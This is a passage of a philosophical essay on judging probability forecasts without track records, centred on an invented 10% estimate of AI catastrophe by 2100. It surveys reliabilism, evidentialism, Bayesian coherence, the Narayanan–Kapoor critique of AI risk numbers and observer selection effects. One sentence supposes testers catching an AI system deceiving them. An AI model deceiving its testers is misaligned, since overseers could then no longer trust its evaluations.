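Repeating this must eventually reduce the share of cases on which the models differ by more than ε to below α. Both models become more accurate, or at least no less accurate, in the process. Roth and colleagues conclude that two people who accept the same data, or the same way of sampling it, cannot agree to disagree about such forecasts. They need on the order of 1/(α³ε²) cases, ignoring logarithmic factors and the required level of confidence, however complicated the models are. With α and ε both at 0.1, this is 100,000 cases, which an insurer may well have but someone studying forecasts about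 new technologies does not.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that the models are right. Roth and colleagues imagine one world where every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another where God chose half of the days at random to be rainy before time began. Records of rain cannot distinguish the two, so two forecasters might agree on 50% in a world where every day's true probability is 0 or 1.

Later work has extended the procedure. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes a version by Du and colleagues in which the two models also agree on the best action in each case. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) is about getting models to agree approximately from the outset, without needing to interact when they make predictions. Both papers deal with models trained on data about many cases.

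Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They can say nothing about his true probability, but they point out that few enough people are in his position that an institution could refer them to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. Ana's forecast is in a worse position, because experts on AI risk would be making forecasts of the same kind as hers, and there is no larger population of similar AI catastrophes for which the models are known to agree.

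### A forecast in an empty overlap

In one of the six invented records for Ana's forecast, for example, 25% of the events happened among forecasts of 10% made by multiplying probabilities. In another, 5% happened among forecasts of 10% made several decades ahead. Suppose a reader wants to correct Ana's forecast, which belongs to both groups, but no forecast that has already resolved belongs to both.

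If he starts with the multiplied forecasts, he raises all those at 10% to 25%, including Ana's. He then lowers the long-range forecasts still at 10% to 5%, but hers stays at 25%. If he starts with the long-range group, hers goes down to 5% and stays there. He could also add both corrections to her original figure, which gives 10 + 15 − 5 = 20%.

| Correction | Resolved multiplied forecasts | Resolved long-range forecasts | Ana's forecast |
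|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied group first | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| Long-range group first | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Both added | 25% | 5% | 20% |

All three corrected methods fit every resolved case in both groups. They differ only on questions like Ana's, and none of those has been resolved, so the procedure for reconciling models can't be used to choose between the methods. The answer could also lie outside the range of 5% to 25%. Perhaps 60% of such events would happen, because combining a long horizon with multiplication might cause errors that neither causes separately.

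If the overlap contained plenty of resolved forecasts, the reader could treat it as a group and use its frequency instead of choosing between the two types. When it contains none, preferring 25% to 5% amounts to treating multiplication as the relevant type and the time horizon as irrelevant. This is a smaller form of the generality problem, because the reader must decide which features of the resolved cases to carry over to the unresolved one, and he cannot settle that by checking calibration on the resolved cases.

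Adding "forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100" to the list of groups would not help either. No cases in that group have resolved, so no forecast can fail there, and 1% and 40% pass just as Ana's 10% does.

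## The view that good reasoning does not consist in accuracy

Evidentialists hold that reasoning is good when it responds properly to the evidence, and that accuracy is at most a usual result of such reasoning. They judge every belief by whether the evidence supports it, even when the process behind the belief has a long record. A reader can therefore ask whether what Ana knew in 2026 supports a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, even though no forecast of such a catastrophe has resolved.

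### Fitting the evidence

Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that a person's attitude towards a claim is justified at a time if and only if it fits the evidence they have at that time. Someone who looks at a green lawn in broad daylight is justified in believing that there is something green in front of them. Nobody is justified in believing that the number of ducks is even, or that it is odd, because our evidence makes the two equally likely. Evidence can also fit a credence, so the definition covers probability forecasts.

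Having good evidence for a belief is not enough to make the belief justified. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, imagines that every clue in a murder case points to the groundskeeper, but that Hercule Poirot believes the groundskeeper did it because of a ouija board reading. Evidentialists therefore add that a person must base the belief on evidence that supports it and have no fuller evidence that fails to support it. Comesaña, in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*, gives the example of Fred, whose grey hair suggests that he is older than nine. If Fred has a condition that turns hair grey early, his hair is no longer a good reason to believe this, but if he also goes to college, the belief is justified again.

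As Beddor notes, the good processes on Goldman's lists usually produce beliefs that the evidence supports and the faulty ones usually don't, so the lists may be appealing because of evidence rather than reliability. Evidentialists can also explain why good reasoning tends to be accurate. If evidence supports a claim by making it probable, a person who follows her evidence believes things that are probably true, given what she knows.

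This view suits a reader of Ana's forecast, who has her evidence but no record of how accurate forecasts like hers have been. It also leads to more lenient grades for people who have looked into a question badly. Feldman and Conee discuss Hilary Kornblith's example of a physicist who is so pleased with his own talk that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection. They say that if he never notices that anyone has objected, he is as justified in believing his theory as he was before the talk, whatever this says about his character. Similarly, Carl, who glanced at one graph and read one article, could get as good a grade as Ana if his 10% fits the little he knows. A reader choosing between their forecasts would also want to know who had more evidence.

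### A careful forecaster in a rigged world

Most evidentialists are internalists, who think that whether a belief is justified depends only on things accessible to the believer's mind. Their best-known argument against reliabilism is the new evil demon problem, which Stewart Cohen raised in 1984. In Beddor's version, Renée's life seems ordinary to her, but a demon causes all her experiences. When she seems to pick up her coffee cup, there is no cup. Her eyesight is thoroughly unreliable, yet she seems justified in trusting it.

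Suppose a forecaster, Mei, reads widely, compares her sources and looks for objections to her own view. Unknown to her, a demon forges the polls and crop reports she relies on, so that events she gives a 90% chance happen only 10% of the time. He then forges the news so that she seems to have been right. Her twin lives in an honest world, has the same evidence, reasons in the same way and is well calibrated. If reliability is what makes beliefs justified, the twin reasons well and Mei reasons badly, though neither could find any difference between them.

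The argument also works without a demon. Comesaña imagines a place where evolution pushes the members of each bird species towards different colours, so each sighting of a black raven makes it less likely that all ravens are black. A visitor who knew nothing of this would still be irrational if each black raven she saw made her more convinced that some ravens were not black.

One reliabilist reply is that Mei is excused but not justified. A driver doing 61 miles an hour in a 60 zone has broken the limit, but nobody would blame him if his speedometer had just failed and showed 59. Beddor answers that Renée seems to be doing more than breaking a rule innocently. When it seems to her that she is sipping coffee, it would be wrong for her to believe that she isn't, or to suspend judgement, so she appears to believe what she should. Mei does too, because to be well calibrated she would have to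 give 10% to things that all her evidence indicates will happen, and she has no reason to do that.

Lyons says that beliefs like Renée's can still have a lesser merit when they come from inferences that would work if their inputs were true. Beddor objects that this doesn't cover what Renée simply sees, and that the merit may not be worth much anyway. Ken, who believes that the moon is made of cheese and that techno is the highest form of art, can validly infer that both are true, and his conclusion would have the same merit. Lyons's reply works better for forecasters than for people looking at coffee cups, because forecasting is mostly inference, and Mei would forecast well with honest data. It doesn't help the visitor among the ravens, because her observations are true and her inference fails.

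Reliabilists can also judge Mei's reasoning by how it performs in normal conditions, which don't include demons. But it is hard to say which conditions are normal. In 1986 Goldman suggested that normal worlds are those that match people's general beliefs about what the actual world is like, but those beliefs could be unjustified or inconsistent. Others say that conditions are normal for a process when it can perform its function in them. The function of eyesight is to represent nearby things accurately, since that is why animals have it. But if Renée's ancestors had always lived under the demon, her eyesight would never have acquired that function, and Beddor points out that she would then have no normal conditions. It is also unclear what conditions are normal for estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster, because people did not acquire that ability by getting such estimates right.

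### A good hunch and no reason to trust it

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability isn't enough to make reasoning good, whereas the demon problem is meant to show that it isn't necessary. His character Norman is clairvoyant, and his hunches are always right, but he has no evidence for or against his having such a power. Norman has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. BonJour thought this belief irrational whether or not Norman thinks he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no reason to think so, and if he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is.

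Suppose that whenever Otto hears a question about the future, a number comes into his head. His numbers are perfectly calibrated and separate likely events from unlikely ones better than anyone else's, but he has never checked any of them. Somebody asks him how likely an AI catastrophe is, and he thinks "10%" and believes it. He seems to have no more right to that credence than someone who got it from a horoscope.

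A reader who knew both Otto's record and Mei's should still rely on Otto. This doesn't contradict BonJour, because the record gives the reader evidence that Otto lacks. The questions of whose number to use and who reasoned well can therefore have different answers, and reliabilism is more attractive as an answer to the first.

Goldman replied that Norman does have evidence against his hunch. If he had a clairvoyant power, he should have noticed by now that beliefs he holds for no apparent reason turn out to be true. Since he hasn't, he ought to conclude that he has no such power. Otto, too, presumably knows that numbers that pop into people's heads are usually worthless. Beddor tests this reply with Baby Norman, who learns by clairvoyance from his cot that his father is in the kitchen. A baby has had no chance to notice that evidence of his power is missing. Beddor is inclined to say his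 belief is justified, though others feel something is still wrong with it.

The reply is plausible, but it uses the notion of evidence, which Goldman had wanted to explain in other terms. In 1979 he proposed that a belief loses its justification if the person could also have used another reliable process that would have led him not to hold it. This works for Art, who ignores the curator's warning about the blue light, since he could have believed her. But suppose a second curator tells Art that the first has mixed up two sculptures. Art's belief is now justified again, but Goldman's proposal still counts it as unjustified, because trusting the first curator is a generally reliable process that he could use.

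The appeal to normal conditions does not always deal with hunches either. It may work for Norman, since most people believe clairvoyance is unreliable. But Keith Lehrer described a man called Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly put a device in his head that gives him exact and correct beliefs about the temperature. The device was made to do this, so it is reliable in the conditions that are normal for it.

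### Two coherent forecasters

Internalist Bayesians have a more exact standard than "fits the evidence". They ask whether a person's credences are coherent and whether she updates them by conditionalization, and they can check both without waiting for any outcome. Suppose Ana gave a 10% chance to a catastrophe and a 95% chance to there being none. She would think $10 a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and $95 a fair price for one that pays $100 if there isn't. Together the bets cost $105 and pay $100 whatever happens, so her credences are incoherent regardless of her forecasting record.

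This standard allows too much. Ira started out certain that the moon is green cheese, which broke no Bayesian rule, and conditionalization will leave him certain of it forever as long as his evidence is logically consistent with it.

Less eccentric people have the same freedom. Dora and Felix, two more invented forecasters, have the same evidence about AI and agree that it is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so each must multiply the odds of a catastrophe by three. Dora started at odds of 1 to 2,997 (about 0.03%) and ends at 1 to 999 (0.1%). Felix started at 1 to 3 (25%) and ends at even odds (50%). Both are coherent and have responded to the evidence exactly as Bayesians require, but Felix's odds are still 999 times Dora's.

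This matters less on questions with plenty of data. Ten more independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the first, would raise Dora's probability to 98% and Felix's to almost 100%. Evidence about an AI catastrophe is seldom so plentiful or so one-sided, and the two may disagree about whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Suppose testers catch an AI system deceiving them. Felix may think this is twice as likely to happen if a catastrophe is coming, and raise his probability to 67%. Dora may think it is half as likely, because it shows that testing works, and lower hers to 0.05%.

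Coherence can at least help them find where they disagree. If Dora accepted all three of Ana's probabilities, she would have to put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more, so she must reject at least one. She might agree that there is a 0.8 chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all work, but give only 0.05 for losing control of it and 0.025 for a catastrophe if that happens. Multiplying these gives 0.001. Felix might say 0.8, 0.8 and 0.78, which comes to about 0.5. Now they know they should talk about control, although 0.05 and 0.8 are equally coherent credences in losing it.

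Asking Dora and Felix which forecast they expect to be more accurate won't help, because under a proper scoring rule each must expect their own to score better. Dora expects a Brier score of about 0.001 for her forecast and 0.25 for Felix's, while Felix expects 0.25 for his and 0.499 for hers.

Some philosophers therefore want a stronger standard. Comesaña believes in an evidential probability function, which determines how likely every claim is given any body of evidence, including none. If it exists, Dora and Felix can't both be right. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to define such a function from the form of sentences alone and failed, but Comesaña thinks this shows only that form is not enough. The alternative is to accept every coherent starting point, which he says would make any reaction to the evidence rational. That may be a good reason to believe in the function, but it doesn't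 provide a way to calculate the probability the function gives to an AI catastrophe.

### Bishop and Conee on whose problem it is

If reasoning is good because it fits the evidence, evidentialists may not need to choose a process type. According to *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, reliabilists have replied that evidentialists face the same problem or, if they don't, that reliabilists can use a parallel solution.

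Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody’s problem*, gives the first answer. His example is Sandra, a doctor who has to decide whether Sam, a heart attack patient, is likely to die within 30 days without special treatment. She uses a simple model:

- If the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours is not above 91, he is at high risk.
- If it is above 91 and he is no older than 62.5, he is at low risk.
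- If he is older than that, he is at high risk only if he has sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat.

Sandra knows that the model is more reliable than doctors. She uses it and concludes that Sam is at low risk. Her belief seems justified because she knows she used a reliable method. An internalist can agree, since this knowledge is in her own mind. But her reasoning also belongs to many other types, so the internalist has to explain why the model's reliability matters rather than the reliability of those other types.

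An explanation of why Sandra's belief is justified must not also justify Paula's beliefs. From noon until 4:55 Paula balances her chequebook, doing a few thousand simple sums, and for the next five minutes she forms absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends them by pointing out that the beliefs she forms between noon and five are extremely reliable, more so than Sandra's model. Sandra's deliberate choice of method doesn't distinguish her from Paula, who also chose hers deliberately. Sandra could argue that her belief is probably true because most beliefs from her method are true, but Paula could make the same argument.

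An internalist could deny that knowing about the method matters, and say that Sandra's information about Sam justifies her belief. Bishop replies that this can't be true of everyone. Someone who knows hardly any American history can be justified in believing that Lincoln was the 16th president because a person she knows to be an expert told her. The internalist might appeal to a basic principle that some methods justify beliefs, but the principle would have to specify which methods, and reliabilists could then use it to choose their types. Bishop claims only that there is no reason to think the internalists' problem is easier than the reliabilists', not that internalists can't find such a principle.

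Conee (2013) disagrees in *The specificity of the generality problem*, arguing that evidentialists can explain why beliefs like Sandra's are justified without facing anything like the generality problem. An evidentialist could say, for example, that Paula knows she formed her optimistic beliefs after 4:55, when she had stopped doing sums, and not just that she formed them between noon and five. Her good record at arithmetic gives her no reason to trust a daydream, so her total evidence does not support those beliefs. Sandra has no such information about her use of the model.

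This seems a good answer to Bishop's examples. His objection about Paula works only if her record between noon and five is her only evidence. An evidentialist can count the record of every type as evidence and ask what the records support together, without treating any one of them as the ground of justification. But Paula's case is easy, because everyone knows how much a record at sums should count when somebody is daydreaming. In Ana's case, the multiplied forecasts and the long-range ones have conflicting records, and no resolved forecast was both. An evidentialist needn't say which type is relevant, but she must say what the two records together support, which is no easier.

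Beddor thinks that evidentialists face a version of the problem for another reason. To explain what is wrong with Poirot's belief, they must say what he based it on, and a basis can be described in as many ways as a process can. Smith's evidence that the tree is a maple can be described as a visual experience, a visual experience in good light, or a visual experience on a Tuesday. Pointing to the exact experience fails for the same reason as Alston's most specific types, since the experience may include a leaf shape that only maples have but that Smith ignored. Similarly, it is hard to tell whether Ana based her 0.5 on the arguments about control or on a feeling that both sides had a point.

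### What Ana's evidence supports

A reader can find some faults in Ana's reasoning without knowing how accurate similar reasoning has been. If one of her arguments about control is invalid, or if she counted the same finding twice because two articles reported it, her figure fits her evidence less well than she thinks. The critic who finds no good argument for her 0.5 therefore has a serious complaint, even if people who reason like her are usually well calibrated.

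It is harder to say which number she should have given. A credence of 0.5 that the number of ducks is even fits the evidence, because nothing favours even over odd and one more duck would turn one into the other. Losing control of AI and keeping it are not interchangeable in this way. Good arguments on both sides don't by themselves make the chance 0.5, any more than they make it 0.2. To get a number from the arguments, a reader needs some idea of how often things happen when the case for them looks this strong, and of how often trends like Ana's continue.

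Evidentialists can accept this and say that facts about similar cases are simply more evidence, and that needing to know about past accuracy doesn't mean that good reasoning consists in accuracy. This is a fair defence of their theory, and it lets a reader take several similarities into account at once. But he still has to decide which cases are similar and how much each should count. If he sets similar cases aside and judges directly what the evidence supports, he may think that Ana's evidence supports 10% while someone else thinks it supports 1%. Once they have checked the arguments for mistakes, they can say little more to resolve the disagreement.

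### Combining evidence and reliability

Each side does well where the other does badly, so several philosophers have tried to combine them. Comesaña's earlier rule, which defined a process type by a belief and the evidence for it, was one attempt. He now thinks that a combined theory must not use the kind of objective probability that Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew rely on. Suppose 70% of leaves with a certain shape come from oaks. You see one and, though you know nothing about oaks, you happen to give a credence of 0.7 that it is an oak leaf because of its shape. Your credence matches the objective probability given your grounds, but only by luck. Ana can be lucky in the same way if she has no idea why her grounds should make a catastrophe 10% likely.

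Comesaña argues that people have to learn contingent facts, such as how often a leaf shape goes with oaks, before they can reasonably rely on them, and that this learning already requires justified beliefs. He therefore replaces objective probability with evidential probability. On his new theory, a credence is justified if the person bases it on evidence that makes the claim exactly that probable, and if she has no fuller evidence that makes it more or less probable. Beliefs that come directly from experience need no further evidence. Mei's careful forecasts are no longer a problem, since evidential probability doesn't depend on whether her world is rigged. Comesaña recognises that this solution may look too easy, and he gives up Goldman's aim of doing without terms like "evidence". His theory doesn't need a success rate for a process type, but it still faces the problem of saying what the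 evidence supports.

Beddor tries to save Goldman's aim by explaining evidence itself in terms of reliability. In one of his two theories, a state of mind gives a person a reason to believe something if she has a reliable process that would lead her from that state to that belief. Otto's hunch gives him a reason to say 10%. But he also has a reason to think that the hunch is no guide to the truth, because sensible reasoning from what he knows about hunches would lead him to that conclusion. This second reason defeats the first. If someone then showed him his excellent record, the record would defeat the second reason, and the hunch would again give him a reason to say 10%. The theory also handles the case of the second curator, which Goldman's proposal could not.

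On the other theory, a starting credence is justified if a reliable process produced it, and a later one is justified if the person reached it from justified credences by a sufficiently reliable way of updating. To explain why people should take account of all their evidence, Beddor uses a theorem by Briggs and Pettigrew. For any plan that does not use conditionalization, some plan that does is more accurate however the world turns out. In the proof, a plan's accuracy is the accuracy of the starting credences plus that of the updated ones. If only the updated credences count, greater accuracy is no longer guaranteed, though conditionalization might still be the most reliable method in normal circumstances.

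Unlike the demand for coherence, this theory can in principle rank Dora above Felix, or the reverse, because their starting credences may have come from processes that differ in reliability. But Beddor says that neither of his theories solves the new evil demon problem or the generality problem. He hopes that an account of normal conditions will solve the first and cognitive science the second. Until then, a reader must decide which processes produced the starting credences and which worlds to score them over. Over the 1,000 invented worlds that fit Ana's evidence, Dora's 0.1% has an average accuracy of 0.970 and Felix's 50% has 0.750. Over the 100 worlds where control is hard, Dora's average falls to 0.701 while Felix's stays at 0.750.

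## The argument that track records cannot grade AI catastrophe estimates

Dora and Felix are invented, but real estimates of the risk from AI also differ by orders of magnitude, and people use them to argue for laws. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on making AI systems share human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify such numbers, and that forecasters' records can't show which estimates to trust. If they are right, a reliabilist will never have a track record to grade Ana by.

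They object to the use of these numbers in public policy, not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, we would want to see the evidence before taking the estimate seriously.

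### Three ways to defend a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by appeal to subjective judgement.

Induction starts from past observations, as when an insurer prices a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers. It works to the extent that whatever produced the past events resembles whatever will produce the next one. Coin tosses are an easy case. With car accidents, using different past data might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. A country leaving the eurozone is harder, since a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from treaties. Extinction caused by AI is much harder still. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but the essay denies that any of these bears on whether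 someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deduction needs a model that both sides trust, and there is one for asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact big enough to threaten humanity, but people have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable model exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must do about as many computations as a brain. According to the essay, such assumptions are far shakier than those about asteroids. They also have no bearing on control.

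That leaves judgement, which the essay describes as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried forecasting expert differed by a factor of at least 100.

Ana used all three routes. She extended a trend to get her 0.8, multiplied her estimates, and chose 0.5 because it seemed right. The essay's complaint applies mainly to the 0.5 and the 0.25, but that still undermines her result, because if only the 0.8 has a proper basis, the product could be anything from 0 to 0.8.

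The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, which allows credences in events that have no precedent. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. They object that these particular probabilities have no good basis, and coherence doesn't supply one, as Dora and Felix found.

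The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the same two authors, repeats the argument and adds to it. It calls a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is zero and research could settle the matter. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The paper puts catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues goals that people did not intend, in the same category, and recommends policies that would help whatever the risk turns out to be. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can distinguish such risks from others.

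The asteroid seems to help the critics. It shows that a speculative risk can have a well-founded probability. Astronomers had a tested way of calculating the 2%, and Ana has no such method. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 20%, her credence should be 10% either way.

In autumn 2026 the authors reposted their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they say that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They add that quantifying forecasts is generally good, and that Narayanan advises an expert forecasting panel on AI. Their follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), calls the warnings of extinction sincere but wrong. It rejects calculations of expected costs and benefits for extinction by AI, though it accepts them for pandemics.

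### Grading the forecaster instead

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate may still say that people should trust it because her other forecasts were good. Narayanan and Kapoor see several obstacles to this defense.

One is that "the reference class problem", as they call it, affects the evaluator as well as the forecaster. They imagine someone who is very good at calling elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. His record on elections would not make anyone expect aliens. In the terms used for Ana, this is the generality problem, since the evaluator is grouping forecasts rather than events. The alien forecast belongs to "forecasts by this man" but not to "election forecasts". The verdict on the aliens is surely right, but he loses some credit simply for making such a claim without evidence, and not every unprecedented forecast lacks evidence.

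They also argue that exaggerating small risks barely affects a forecaster's score. Suppose forecaster A gives AI extinction a probability of 1%, forecaster B gives it one in a million, and A has the better record. A might still badly overestimate rare events. When an event that A put at 1% doesn't happen, it adds only 0.0001 to A's total Brier score. If an ordinary event then happens that A put at 70% and B at 60%, it adds 0.07 less to A's total than to B's, enough to offset 700 of those overestimates. A reader who cares about rare events should therefore not choose between A and B by their overall scores.

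Long-range forecasts also take too long to resolve. According to the essay, reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, might overcome this obstacle but would leave the other two.

The lack of a track record to check these estimates against matters more if they are biased, and Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think they are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. If election forecasters favoured incumbents, a few elections would reveal the bias, but there is no comparable series of outcomes to reveal a bias in extinction estimates.

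The authors also blame the scoring rules. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, so anyone who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. They infer, less convincingly, that a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk should report the higher end of her range. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Her best report is the average, about 0.5%, which looks high next to one in a million. But if she faced many such cases, about 0.5% of the events would happen, so the report is well calibrated and the score has not inflated it.

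### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about small risks with a thought experiment. In it, the true probabilities of some events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she says 1% when the truth is 0.2%. F is better by construction. They calculate that, for a 95% chance that F has the better score, a judge would need on the order of 100 million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates small risks, the error is "simply empirically undetectable".

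These huge numbers depend on a detail of the set-up, which is that F and G forecast two different sets of events. Let *m* be the average gap between their scores per question and *s* the standard deviation of that gap, a measure of how much luck moves it about. F has a 95% chance of being ahead after roughly

*N* = (1.645 × *s*/*m*)²

questions, where 1.645 is the one-sided 95% point of the normal distribution. With the Brier score, *m* is 0.01³/3, or about 0.00000033, because G goes wrong on only one question in a hundred and then only slightly. If the questions are different, *s* is about 0.28, since either forecaster may happen to get events that are easy to score well on. This gives about 1.9 trillion.

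If F and G answer the same questions, they give the same probability on 99 out of 100 and get the same score on those, whatever happens. The luck common to both cancels out, so *s* falls to about 0.00006 and *N* to about 81,000. If the judge also restricts the test to events with true probabilities below 1%, where F and G disagree, *N* falls to about 800.

| Test | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
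|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's order of magnitude | 1 trillion | 100 million |
| Different questions, with the constant factors they leave out | 1.9 trillion | 2.1 billion |
| Same questions | 81,000 | 108,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 810 | 1,080 |

Only the first row comes from the essay. The others are a recalculation that no published source has checked. The last two rows are rough because only four or five of the events on which F and G disagree would happen, too few for the normal distribution to fit well. They also give F only a 95% chance of being ahead. For F's lead to be statistically significant with the same probability, the judge would need about four times as many questions.

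In practice, people often do compare forecasters on the same questions. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, for example, presents a statistical method that works from the differences between two forecasters' scores, and tests it on real forecasts of baseball and the weather. Even then, ordinary comparisons need many questions. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated a perfect forecaster against several imperfect ones, with true probabilities again spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24% of tournaments with 50 questions. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, estimates in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell skill from luck. Catching G takes perhaps ten times as many, if someone chooses the questions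 for the purpose.

### Three hundred events at 1%

A reader can test whether 1% forecasts are too high using one forecaster's record alone. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, and none happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so a reader can reject them at the usual 5% level.

This test would often miss G's error. The events she puts at 1% have an average true probability of 0.5%, so there is only a 22% chance that none of 300 such events would happen. But G's error is mild, and the essay is mainly concerned with people who overestimate small risks by orders of magnitude. If A says 1% whenever the truth is one in a million, almost certainly none of 300 events will happen, and A will fail the test. Larger forecasts take fewer events to check. For Ana's 10%, 29 independent events would be enough if none happened, since the chance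 of that would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. The test becomes impractical only for tiny forecasts. Rejecting one in a million as too high would take about three million events, none of which happened.

The required sample size is within reach. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write varied forecasting questions and determine the answers, automatically and at scale. Somebody could use it to generate hundreds of questions about unlikely events that can be resolved by next year.

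However, the test requires independent events, and questions about AI may not be independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI is hard to control, and that 300 possible disasters will all happen if it is and none will if it isn't. A forecaster who gives each disaster a 1% chance is exactly right, but 99% of the time none will happen and the test will wrongly reject her. Choosing unrelated events, such as bank failures, earthquakes and upsets in sport, would avoid this problem. But a reader would then have to show that estimating the chance of an earthquake is the same type of process as estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a larger sample won't help with that. The example of the aliens comes closer to this difficulty than the thought experiment about F and G, which makes the obstacle look like a shortage of data.

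### Hickman's reply

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends putting numbers on unprecedented events. She points out that people make claims about the future all the time, and that words are vaguer than numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write of policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and readers will interpret that word differently.

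In her main example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day, the first to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and the second 80%, so they have found a nearer-term event they disagree about.

Stating numbers is even more useful than she says, because it reveals that the first person's estimates are inconsistent. If there is a 1% chance of the attack, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe given the attack, that path alone contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the total this person started with. The first person therefore has to change one of the figures. Somebody who had said only that the risk was negligible might never have noticed the inconsistency. This is a good reason to state a probability,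 but not to believe that it is accurate.

Hickman also argues that forecasters can do well without a clear reference class. On 15 December 2021, the Metaculus community put the chance of Russia invading Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. Its estimate had risen to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters did better than that article, but this is one question, chosen after the answer was known, and countries have invaded their neighbours many times before.

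Her strongest point concerns people's records on AI itself. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves probably has a poor understanding of it, and a group that is usually right about this probably has a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they think people can demonstrate skill at forecasting AI milestones and that this skill is evidence of how well they will forecast later ones. Such a record would bear directly on Ana's 0.8 but much less on her 0.5 for losing control, because a person can predict benchmark scores accurately without knowing whether people will be able to control the system that gets them.

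A reader who commented under the essay asked how it can say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk reliably. The essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and for that reason does not examine whether forecasters might underestimate the risk. That is a respectable position about what governments may do, but it doesn't make a low estimate any better supported than a high one. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also a forecast without a track record.

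### Past predictions of the end of the world

Earlier predictions that humanity was about to die out are the one set of past forecasts that closely resembles Ana's. All of them failed, and people often cite this as a reason not to worry about AI. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. It grants that each prediction's reasoning deserves separate evaluation, but suggests that the large number of widely expected technological apocalypses points to a common pattern in how such ideas spread.

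Whatever the pattern, the failures are weaker evidence than they seem. As in the invented record of 30 extinction predictions, anyone alive to keep score will find that all of them failed, however great the danger was. *Observer selection effects* describes the same mistake with bombers returning from missions in the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald advised adding armour where the returning planes had no holes, since planes hit there had not come back. The mistake would have been to armour the places where the returning planes had been hit.

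In each of 1,000 imagined worlds, humanity faces 30 independent dangers. Each danger has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and someone predicts that it will. Humanity survives in about 42 of these worlds, and historians in all of them find that 30 out of 30 predictions failed. In another 1,000 worlds, each danger has only a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. Humanity survives in about 970 of them, and historians there find exactly the same record. If a historian considers only what the record would look like given that she is there to read it, she would expect the same record in both groups, so she cannot use it to infer how dangerous her world was.

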